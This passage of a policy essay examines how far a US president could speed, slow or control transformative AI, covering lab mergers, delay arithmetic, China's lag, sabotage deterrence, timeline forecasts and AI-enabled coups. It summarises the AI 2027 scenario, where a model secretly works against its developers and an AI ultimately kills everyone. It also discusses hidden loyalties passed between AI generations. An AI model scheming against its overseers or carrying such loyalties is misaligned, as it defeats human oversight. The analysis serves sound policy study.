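Lasting inefficiency would do more damage than a difficult first year. If bureaucracy made the merged project 20 per cent slower than the laboratories would have been, the project would lose its 3.5-month advantage in about a year and a half. Turning off the services that customers pay for would increase its research compute by two thirds, on Dylan Patel's figures, but would also end the income that pays for the chips. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

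Pooling may also help less than the table suggests. Dylan Patel says laboratories use only a small part of their compute for the main training run because coordinating many clusters on one job is hard, and a merger would not make that easier. The extra chips would mostly go to experiments, which help a project only if it has enough good ideas to test.

These problems count against a merger only if its aim is speed. A president who wanted AI to advance more slowly might welcome the delay, and a single project could stop to investigate a worrying result without falling behind an American rival. But a muddled reorganisation would slow safety research too.

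### When AI does the research

AI that does AI research weakens the strongest objection to a takeover, which is that the experts can leave. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel said that models were still far from doing a white-collar worker's whole job. But he estimated that the number of AI workers of a given ability that a leading laboratory can run is growing about tenfold a year, because the laboratories' compute grows four- to fivefold and each level of ability needs only about a third as much compute as it did the year before. If OpenAI has the equivalent of 10 million AI workers this year, it would have 100 million next year and a billion the year after.

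Resignations could do much less damage to a laboratory once AI can lead research. To take invented numbers, if people led 80 per cent of the work and half of them resigned, the laboratory would lose 40 per cent of its research. If AI led 90 per cent, the laboratory would lose only 5 per cent when half of the people resigned. A state with the model's weights and the chips could then run as many copies of the best AI researcher as the chips allowed. Those copies could also read every experiment record in the merged laboratories, so a planner would have far more of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought no centre could collect.

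Anthropic is trying to build AI that improves AI as soon as it can. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of the company's business plan and says it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. A president who waited a year or two might therefore find a takeover much easier than it would be today.

Waiting also has a drawback, because an interruption does more harm when progress is faster. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that AI might make three to six years of progress in a single year once it is improving itself. A three-month interruption would then lose as much progress as laboratories now make in 9 to 18 months, while merging all five would gain at most 11 months' worth. Pooled chips could also speed up progress by running more AI researchers. If the pace rises with the square root of compute, as in the illustration at the start, 3.5 times the compute would nearly double it, and the project would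 make up the three lost months in about three and a half. Until then it would be behind the point the separate laboratories would have reached, at a time when a few months might decide who leads.

Automation also increases the quantity of research more than it improves the quality. Thousands of copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so a project that relied on them might explore fewer ideas than five laboratories with different models. Somebody also has to judge whether the AI's results are sound and whether the next system is safe to build. For now, the people best able to make those judgments are employed by the laboratories, and a forced merger could drive them away.

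## Whether rivals and markets undo a leader's choice

Even a president who gained full control of American AI research might not change when transformative AI arrives. If the American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones could carry on, and customers would buy from whoever was still selling. The strongest form of this objection is that a technology appears once its prerequisites exist, and that competition then makes everyone adopt it. Vinge warned that a leader who refuses the technology only lets someone else develop it first.

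### Computing through wars and depressions

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how much calculation a thousand dollars could buy in each year since about 1900. The chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The points rise fairly smoothly through five kinds of machine, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, with no obvious dip during the world wars or the Great Depression. In Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson takes this to mean that politics and the economy have no visible effect on the pace of technology.

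The chart is too coarse to prove that. Because it spans a century, a two-year delay shifts the line by only 2 per cent of the chart's width, too little to notice among scattered points. Yet two years could easily decide which country gets superintelligence first. The chart also plots the best machines from anywhere, so it can't show whether a leader changed which country was ahead.

The economist William Nordhaus measured progress in computing over a century and a half and found that computers began improving much faster around the Second World War. Governments paid for some of the most important machines of that period, including Colossus, which Britain built to break German codes, and ENIAC, which the US Army funded to calculate artillery tables. States can apparently speed computing up, but it is harder to tell from this record whether they could slow it down, because no government tried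 to halt it worldwide.

### Inventions that several people made

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) whether progress depends on particular people. They listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen and natural selection. Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), drew on 264 such cases. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and more than three in the rest. Merton suspected that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if they had not stopped working on them once they were beaten.

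The historian Derek de Solla Price offered a way to turn these counts into a probability in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In his model, there are as many researchers as discoveries to make, and each researcher picks one at random. About 37 per cent of the discoveries go unmade, 37 per cent have one discoverer, 18 per cent have two and 6 per cent have three. This gives three times as many pairs as triples, close to Merton's ratio of 3.5.

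In this model, if an average of n researchers pick each discovery and one drops out, the chance that someone else makes the same discovery is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is 63 per cent when n is 1 and 95 per cent when n is 3. In frontier AI the chance is probably closer to 95 per cent, because several rich laboratories pursue much the same ideas.

But even if somebody else would have made a discovery, they might have made it much later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists did not rediscover them until 1900. And when several people make the same discovery at once, one of them can still end up controlling it. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Someone was clearly going to invent it, but Bell's patents gave his company control of the American telephone business until the 1890s.

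AI progress also depends on chips. A researcher who thinks of a better training method may need thousands of chips to test it, and a government can restrict access to them even after the idea is widely known.

### Why competition favours some technologies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, describes in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) how competition could push societies towards the same technologies whatever their leaders prefer. A society that rejects a source of wealth or military power falls behind those that accept it. It must then copy them or risk losing its independence. Eventually, most surviving societies have the technology, and its spread looks inevitable.

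Foreign competition eventually undid Japan's restrictions on firearms, but it took much longer than any ruler's reign. Japan's rulers restricted the making of firearms from the early 1600s, and the country fell far behind Europe in weapons. With no serious enemy nearby, it suffered little for two centuries. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

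Dafoe says that whether technology or human choice seems to drive events depends partly on the scale of the analysis. Technological determinism explains events best across many societies and long periods. Individual choices have more effect at smaller scales, such as one country during a president's four-year term.

The mechanism also depends on the technology giving its adopters a substantial advantage. In 1969 Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. The United States still never restarted its own, partly because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. AI is much harder to give up because it earns companies money and could increase military power. Dafoe's account is therefore a good reason to expect any unilateral ban on advanced AI to fail eventually,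 but it doesn't show how long the ban would last or what it would achieve in the meantime.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the leading country would reach capability A(t) at time t if it never stopped. An independent rival that is g months behind and moves at the same speed has capability A(t − g). If the leader stops for h months and then resumes, its capability afterwards is A(t − h). The world frontier is whichever of the two is higher, so the delay is the smaller of the two numbers:

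delay = min(g, h)

If the leading country stops for 24 months and its rival is 8 months behind, nobody advances the frontier for the first 8 months. The rival then takes the lead and is 16 months ahead when the stop ends. The world reaches every later level of capability 8 months late. A 6-month stop would delay the world by 6 months and leave the country 2 months ahead, as would running at half speed for a year.

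By the same formula, a head of government can cause a longer delay than a company that stops on its own. If one American laboratory stops and the next is a month behind, the delay is one month. If the president stops every American laboratory, the nearest rival is in China, and on these figures the delay rises to 8 months.

The answer changes if the rival depends on copying the leader. Suppose it catches up at the usual speed but then, with nobody left to copy, advances at only a fraction r of that speed. When the stop ends,

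delay = g + (1 − r)(h − g)

At half speed, the delay is 8 + ½ × 16 = 16 months. If the rival can only copy, the delay is the full 24 months. If the rival stops too, for s months, the delay is the smaller of h and g + s. A stop could also help the rival by sending it customers, money and researchers. If the rival moved a quarter faster from the start, it would make 30 months of progress in 24, and the delay would be only 2 months.

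| What the rival does during a 24-month stop | World delay when it ends | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on at the same speed | 8 months | Rival, by 16 |
| Speeds up by a quarter | 2 months | Rival, by 22 |
| Catches up, then goes at half speed | 16 months | Rival, by 8 |
| Can only copy | 24 months | Neither |
| Also stops, for 6 months | 14 months | Rival, by 10 |
| Also stops, for 24 months | 24 months | Leader, by 8 |

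The last row holds only if no third country is close behind. If one were 18 months behind and kept going, the delay would be 18 months.

### How far behind the followers are

The figure of 8 months comes from CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about 2 months behind.

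The choice of test makes a similar difference for open-weight models in general. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag behind closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to public questions.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also found that open-weight models from any country have been about 4 months behind closed ones since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put that gap at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

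The gap may have narrowed since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, so the size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

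Business Today (2026) reported an even smaller gap, citing Stanford's AI Index, which found that the difference between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March. But a small difference in score can represent months of work. The gap also varies by task. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in tests of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

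All these comparisons use public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than it looks.

With a gap of 3 to 8 months, a two-year American stop would give the world only 3 to 8 extra months if China continued at full speed. If China slowed to half speed after taking the lead, the same formula gives 13.5 to 16 months. The rival's speed once it is in front therefore matters more than the exact gap, but is much harder to measure. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so there is no evidence from that period of how fast Chinese laboratories advance without a leader to follow.

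There is some evidence that Chinese companies rely less on copying than American companies suggest. She Zongming (2026) points out in *Chinese Models Went Quiet for Two Months: Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is only one model, though, and Moonshot might have collected useful answers from American models before the defences improved.

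China's smaller share of the world's chips would probably slow it at the frontier. Its focus on applications instead of AGI, which Kyle Chan described to a congressional committee in April 2026, might also slow it. But if the United States stopped, the chance to lead could change that focus.

### How rivals respond to a race

Rivals can also undo an attempt to go faster. A national project rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the project extremely dangerous. If China believed that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded.

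They see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres would be hard to hide, and spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project. Or China might hope to win the race itself, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety. Even if the United States won, it might not be able to control the machine it had built.

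*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet seem determined to race for superintelligence. An American project meant to beat China could therefore push China into racing.

Katzke and Futerman don't think a race is inevitable. The two companies in the earlier payoff table each did better by racing whatever the other did. Countries, they argue, face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Then:

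- holding back gives 10p on average
- racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p

Holding back is better if 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p only has to exceed one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Inspectors could give a country that much confidence without catching every violation.

However, the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed one half. If it were worth 11, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, as the companies do. A president will value racing alone highly if confident that engineers could control a superintelligence, and much less if expecting war or disaster. Two presidents facing the same rival could therefore reasonably choose differently.

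Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, but laboratories now sell their best models to millions of customers and use similar models to develop the next ones, often in the same data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

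Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes another way rivalry could slow AI down. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence could secretly sabotage the project, attack it openly with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much to gain from trying to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives that states already have, not calling for attacks.

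A rival could impose a stop through sabotage. Harris and Harris described cheap attacks that could disable a data centre for six months. If one attack halted an entire American project for that long, it would reduce an 8-month lead to 2 months. A second such attack would put the United States 4 months behind.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that MAIM would become unstable as defences improved. If AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government might then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking a nuclear war.

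Governments would also struggle to know when to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that existing tests are imprecise. A government might bomb a harmless project, or miss a software-driven intelligence explosion in an ordinary data centre. Supporters could reply that uncertainty also deters, because a country that doesn't know what its rival will tolerate has reason to be cautious. That worked during the Cold War, though with several near misses.

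### Early choices that last

Even if competition ensures that a technology arrives, it may not determine what form the technology takes. For example, in the 1950s engineers were considering several kinds of nuclear reactor. The US Navy, under Hyman Rickover, chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and the first large American civilian plant used a similar design. The experience manufacturers gained with it made the next plant easier to build, and most of the world's power reactors are now cooled by ordinary water.

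The economist Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, small early events can decide which technology wins. This is called path dependence.

A simple urn model shows why timing matters. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. Each turn, a player draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The expected share of red balls after many turns is one half, but it rises to two thirds if the first draw is red. If the urn already holds 50 of each colour, one more red ball raises the expected share only to 50.5 per cent.

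A president could use government purchases to help establish a design for AI chips. If the government started early and bought only chips with built-in features for verifying where they are and what they compute, manufacturers might find it cheaper to include those features in every chip than to make two versions. But users can abandon an established design when a much better one appears, and AI changes so fast that they will have many chances to do so.

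### Changing the order of arrival

A leader who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to get protection in place first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this idea in 2002, and Dafoe later worked on it with Jonas Sandbrink and others in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which recommends delaying technologies that increase risk while speeding up those that reduce it.

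This makes a short delay more valuable. Suppose an AI able to disable power grids is 24 months away, and the software to defend them is 30 months away. The world would be exposed for 6 months. Delaying the AI by 8 months would close that gap, and so would speeding up work on the defences by a quarter. Either could prevent a disaster without changing the eventual level of technology.

Rivals have less reason to undo a leader's choice to adopt a safety measure, and if they copy it, the benefit grows. In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without authorisation. The Soviet Union would have gained nothing if those weapons had been easier to fire.

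Protective research is sometimes hard to separate from other research. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, but it also helped make chatbots popular enough to start a commercial race. Similarly, people can learn how to attack computer systems by studying defences against hacking. Security for data centres and equipment for inspectors are easier to separate, because neither makes a model much more capable.

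### Dependence on a few chip suppliers

The argument that others will step in also assumes they can get the chips. A few companies control essential steps in making them, so a president who persuades a few governments can hold back many competitors. In 2019 the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML send China an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, and ASML has never delivered one there. In the delay formula, such controls can widen the gap g and reduce the speed r at which a rival could continue alone.

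Chinese companies have got round some of these limits, for example by renting chips in other countries. Lambert (2026) discusses this "remote access loophole" in *Podcast #21* and links to a November ChinaTalk article predicting that a new rule on remote access will slow Chinese AI. Controls also encourage China to replace foreign suppliers, as the Shenzhen prototype shows, and they don't stop people from downloading existing models.

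These controls work slowly, so a president who may later want a long pause has to decide on chip exports well beforehand. Every advanced chip the United States sells to China now could shorten the delay an American pause would achieve.

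## Why the leader in office at the time could matter more than usual

A singularity could give whoever held office more influence than usual, for three reasons. First, rivals, courts and voters usually have months or years to undo a leader's choice. If AI squeezed several years of progress into a few months, some of their corrections would come too late. Second, AI might replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a leader needs. Third, early decisions about who controls AI might be very hard to reverse.

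### The president in AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a detailed story about how such a period might go. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. Vance has read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

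In the AI 2027 scenario, an aide gives the president a memo in February 2027 with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. Technology executives advise against nationalisation, so the president only adds security requirements to a contract. Chinese spies then steal OpenBrain's best model. By June, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. By September, it makes that much every week, and researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, after a leak to the press, the White House and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

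The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes six to four to slow down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. In February 2028 the president turns down a deal with China and chooses to race. Superintelligence arrives in April, seven months before the presidential election.

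Congress sends out subpoenas during all this but passes little except payments to displaced workers. The courts could also fall behind. In June 2027, compute is still growing at its normal rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast as usual. At that pace, laboratories would make roughly ten months of progress in the two months the Supreme Court took to stop Truman from seizing the steel mills, and two and a half years of progress in the half-year Anthropic waited for its two main rulings.

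The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that AI could compress years of advances into months and outstrip human oversight. Nobody knows whether AI research will speed up this much. METR (2025), a group that tests AI systems, surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 generalist forecasters because specialists disagreed so much about the effects of automated research.

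Even if it does, the president may not be the one who gains. A committee that includes company executives makes the most important decision in the story, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Later, the president asks an AI for advice on foreign policy. A leader with a week to decide something very technical may have to accept whatever their human or AI advisers recommend. The story also can't show that a different president would have chosen differently, because it describes what its writers found most plausible and gives the president hardly any personality.

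Two of *AI 2027*'s political assumptions already look wrong. In the scenario, Xi starts nationalising Chinese AI research by the middle of 2026, but AI Futures Project now accepts that he probably hasn't. The scenario also gives OpenBrain a clear lead over its American rivals, but in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two other companies are only a month behind it. A president would find it harder to direct three close competitors through one committee.

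### When a leader no longer needs people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who ran the defence ministry and the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. Aschenbrenner's case for trusting a government with superintelligence relies on this sort of refusal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for cooperative soldiers and officials, even in established democracies.

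A head of state could insist that military robots and government AI systems obey their commands above all others. An AI system's developers could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would pass on when it helped design its successor. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Company executives and generals could attempt some of this too, so the advantage is not limited to heads of state.

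A leader could gain the means to stage a coup without anyone having planned one. In one of Forethought's examples, officials hurry to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority. Even a small robot force could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

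Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers:

- train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup
- let independent groups test the systems and look for hidden loyalties
- protect models even from the company's own senior executives
- share their best capabilities with several independent organisations

They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures would need their own technical experts. They also advise governments against merging AI projects unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

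The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that no one person could remove some of them, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a small test of this. The company kept its limits, but the government soon had another supplier.

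The most practical objection is that AI can't replace soldiers and officials until governments have adopted it widely, and they adopt technology slowly. Even in *AI 2027*, procurement rules slow the Pentagon down. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that leaders who use AI to seize power have to trust it not to take power for itself, because they no longer have people who could keep it in check. This risk should deter a careful leader, but a reckless one might try anyway.

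AI Futures Project is more hopeful, arguing that if developers can make AI loyal to one person, they can very likely make it loyal to the law. A lot may therefore depend on who is in office when the armed forces first write the rules for such systems.

### Whether early choices would last

Past rulers grew old, and their helpers sometimes turned on them, whereas AI systems don't age and loyal ones would not defect. Forethought therefore suggests that the leaders of a successful coup could stay in power indefinitely and have AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. If their country had pulled far ahead of the others, they might also control the rest of the world. Writers on the subject call such a lasting outcome "lock-in".

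Lock-in, in which a regime lasts for ever, requires its yearly chance of ending to keep falling. A regime with a constant 5 per cent chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average. Cutting the chance to 0.1 per cent raises the average to 1,000 years, but the regime still ends eventually. If the chance instead started at 5 per cent and halved every year, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of never ending.

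Loyalty would also have to survive each new generation of AI. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the loyalty of the last, the chance that all of them had kept it would fall below half after 69 generations, or about 17 years at one generation every three months. A regime could improve these odds by keeping an old, trusted model to check new ones, or by halting development, but halting is risky while a rival state carries on. At present, nobody can reliably give an AI the goals they want in the first place.

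The people in charge may disagree with one another. *AI 2027* says that in its slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee could probably keep power permanently but might give it up. Members who wanted to keep democracy could alert Congress or the press, and a divided committee could not turn all the AI systems against Congress.

Milder forms of persistence are common. The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, gave every state the same number of senators and barred later generations from changing this without the consent of the states that would lose out. Wyoming still has as many senators as California. A president who got AI systems to treat presidential orders as final might create an equally durable rule, though the power would pass to the next president.

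### The chance that it happens in one term

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, about 2.13 years after early December 2026. If, for illustration, the critical period has a constant 20 per cent chance of starting in any given year, the chance that it starts before his term ends is 1 − 0.8^2.13, or 38 per cent.

Published forecasts can replace the invented 20 per cent. If a forecaster gives a milestone a chance F of arriving within D years, and the yearly chance is constant, the chance that it arrives within T years is

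1 − (1 − F)^(T/D)

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times, though they never made AGI in 2027 more likely than not. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2027 was the most likely single year, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

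In its next update, in the summer, the group found that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. The update also included a simple model in which u is the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when u reached 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028, within Trump's term. But Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for u, from a METR study, was only 1.04. If u starts there, the growth takes about 44 months, and the automated coder arrives in spring 2030, under the next president.

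The table applies the formula to three forecasts from 2026. Brendan Halstead, another author of the summer update, gave the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. In early September, as a reader of the update noted, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033. The slowest forecast comes from the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its typical member gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplied together, these give a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

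| Forecast | Before 20 January 2029 | During the next president's four years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 20 per cent a year | 38% | 37% | 89% |
| Halstead, automated coder | 44% | 28% | 84% |
| Metaculus, AGI | 20% | 28% | 66% |
| Expert panel, AGI | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Halstead's milestone covers only coding, while the expert panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Kokotajlo gives higher odds than any in the table. According to another comment on the update, his median forecast for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work is November 2028, which means slightly better than even odds that it arrives before Trump leaves office.

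Under the two AGI forecasts, the next president is more likely than Trump to be in office at the critical time. The last column shows the advantage of a leader without a term limit. Xi is 73, and nothing in Chinese law or party rules requires him to retire, though he could die or lose power. If such a leader had a 10 per cent chance of leaving office each year, and the critical period had the illustrative 20 per cent chance of starting each year, the leader would still be in office when it started about 68 per cent of the time.

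A president might also be in office for only part of the period. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after a superhuman coder. The illustrative figures give only a 26 per cent chance that such a nine-month period would start and finish before 20 January 2029.

Leaders can also influence these odds. AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A president who delayed this progress by eight months would cut the illustrative 38 per cent to 28 per cent and leave more of the important decisions to a successor.

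### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a short critical period. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new AI method changes the world only after people have built useful products with it and organisations have learned to use them. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If AI takes 30 years to transform the economy, seven or eight presidential terms will pass, and each new president can correct some of the last one's mistakes.

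They also think that preparing for a singularity could do harm. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, they write that defence against superintelligence requires "concentrating power and exercising central control over AI technology". They worry more about people misusing ordinary AI, and to counter that they would rather spread powerful AI widely and keep any one group from controlling it. They don't think a compromise between the two approaches would work. On their view, a president who centralised AI to prepare for an emergency might create the excessive power that people fear.

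Some readers of that blog made a similar complaint about *Plan A*, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, saying that whoever decided how fast AI may advance could abuse that power. The plan's supporters can reply that it would give voters more say, since at least three presidential elections would take place before superintelligence arrived. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the United States and China, followed by a cautious decade in which people could still reverse course. But a leader would have to make the deal first, probably within a few years. One reader compared this to Nixon's opening to China, which perhaps no other president could have managed.

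The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with three *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They mainly disagree about how likely that is.

Economic statistics don't yet settle the question. One sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed yearly economic growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent. In July 2026, American growth was 2.1 per cent and unemployment was 4.2 per cent. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption, but they are little guide to research inside the laboratories. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI surpasses every human AI researcher months before it transforms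 the economy.

Slow adoption therefore weakens some of the three arguments more than others. A leader could have to make decisions very quickly for a few months even if most businesses had barely started to use AI. But a leader can't replace soldiers and officials with AI until the army and the civil service have adopted it, and until then they can still refuse an order.
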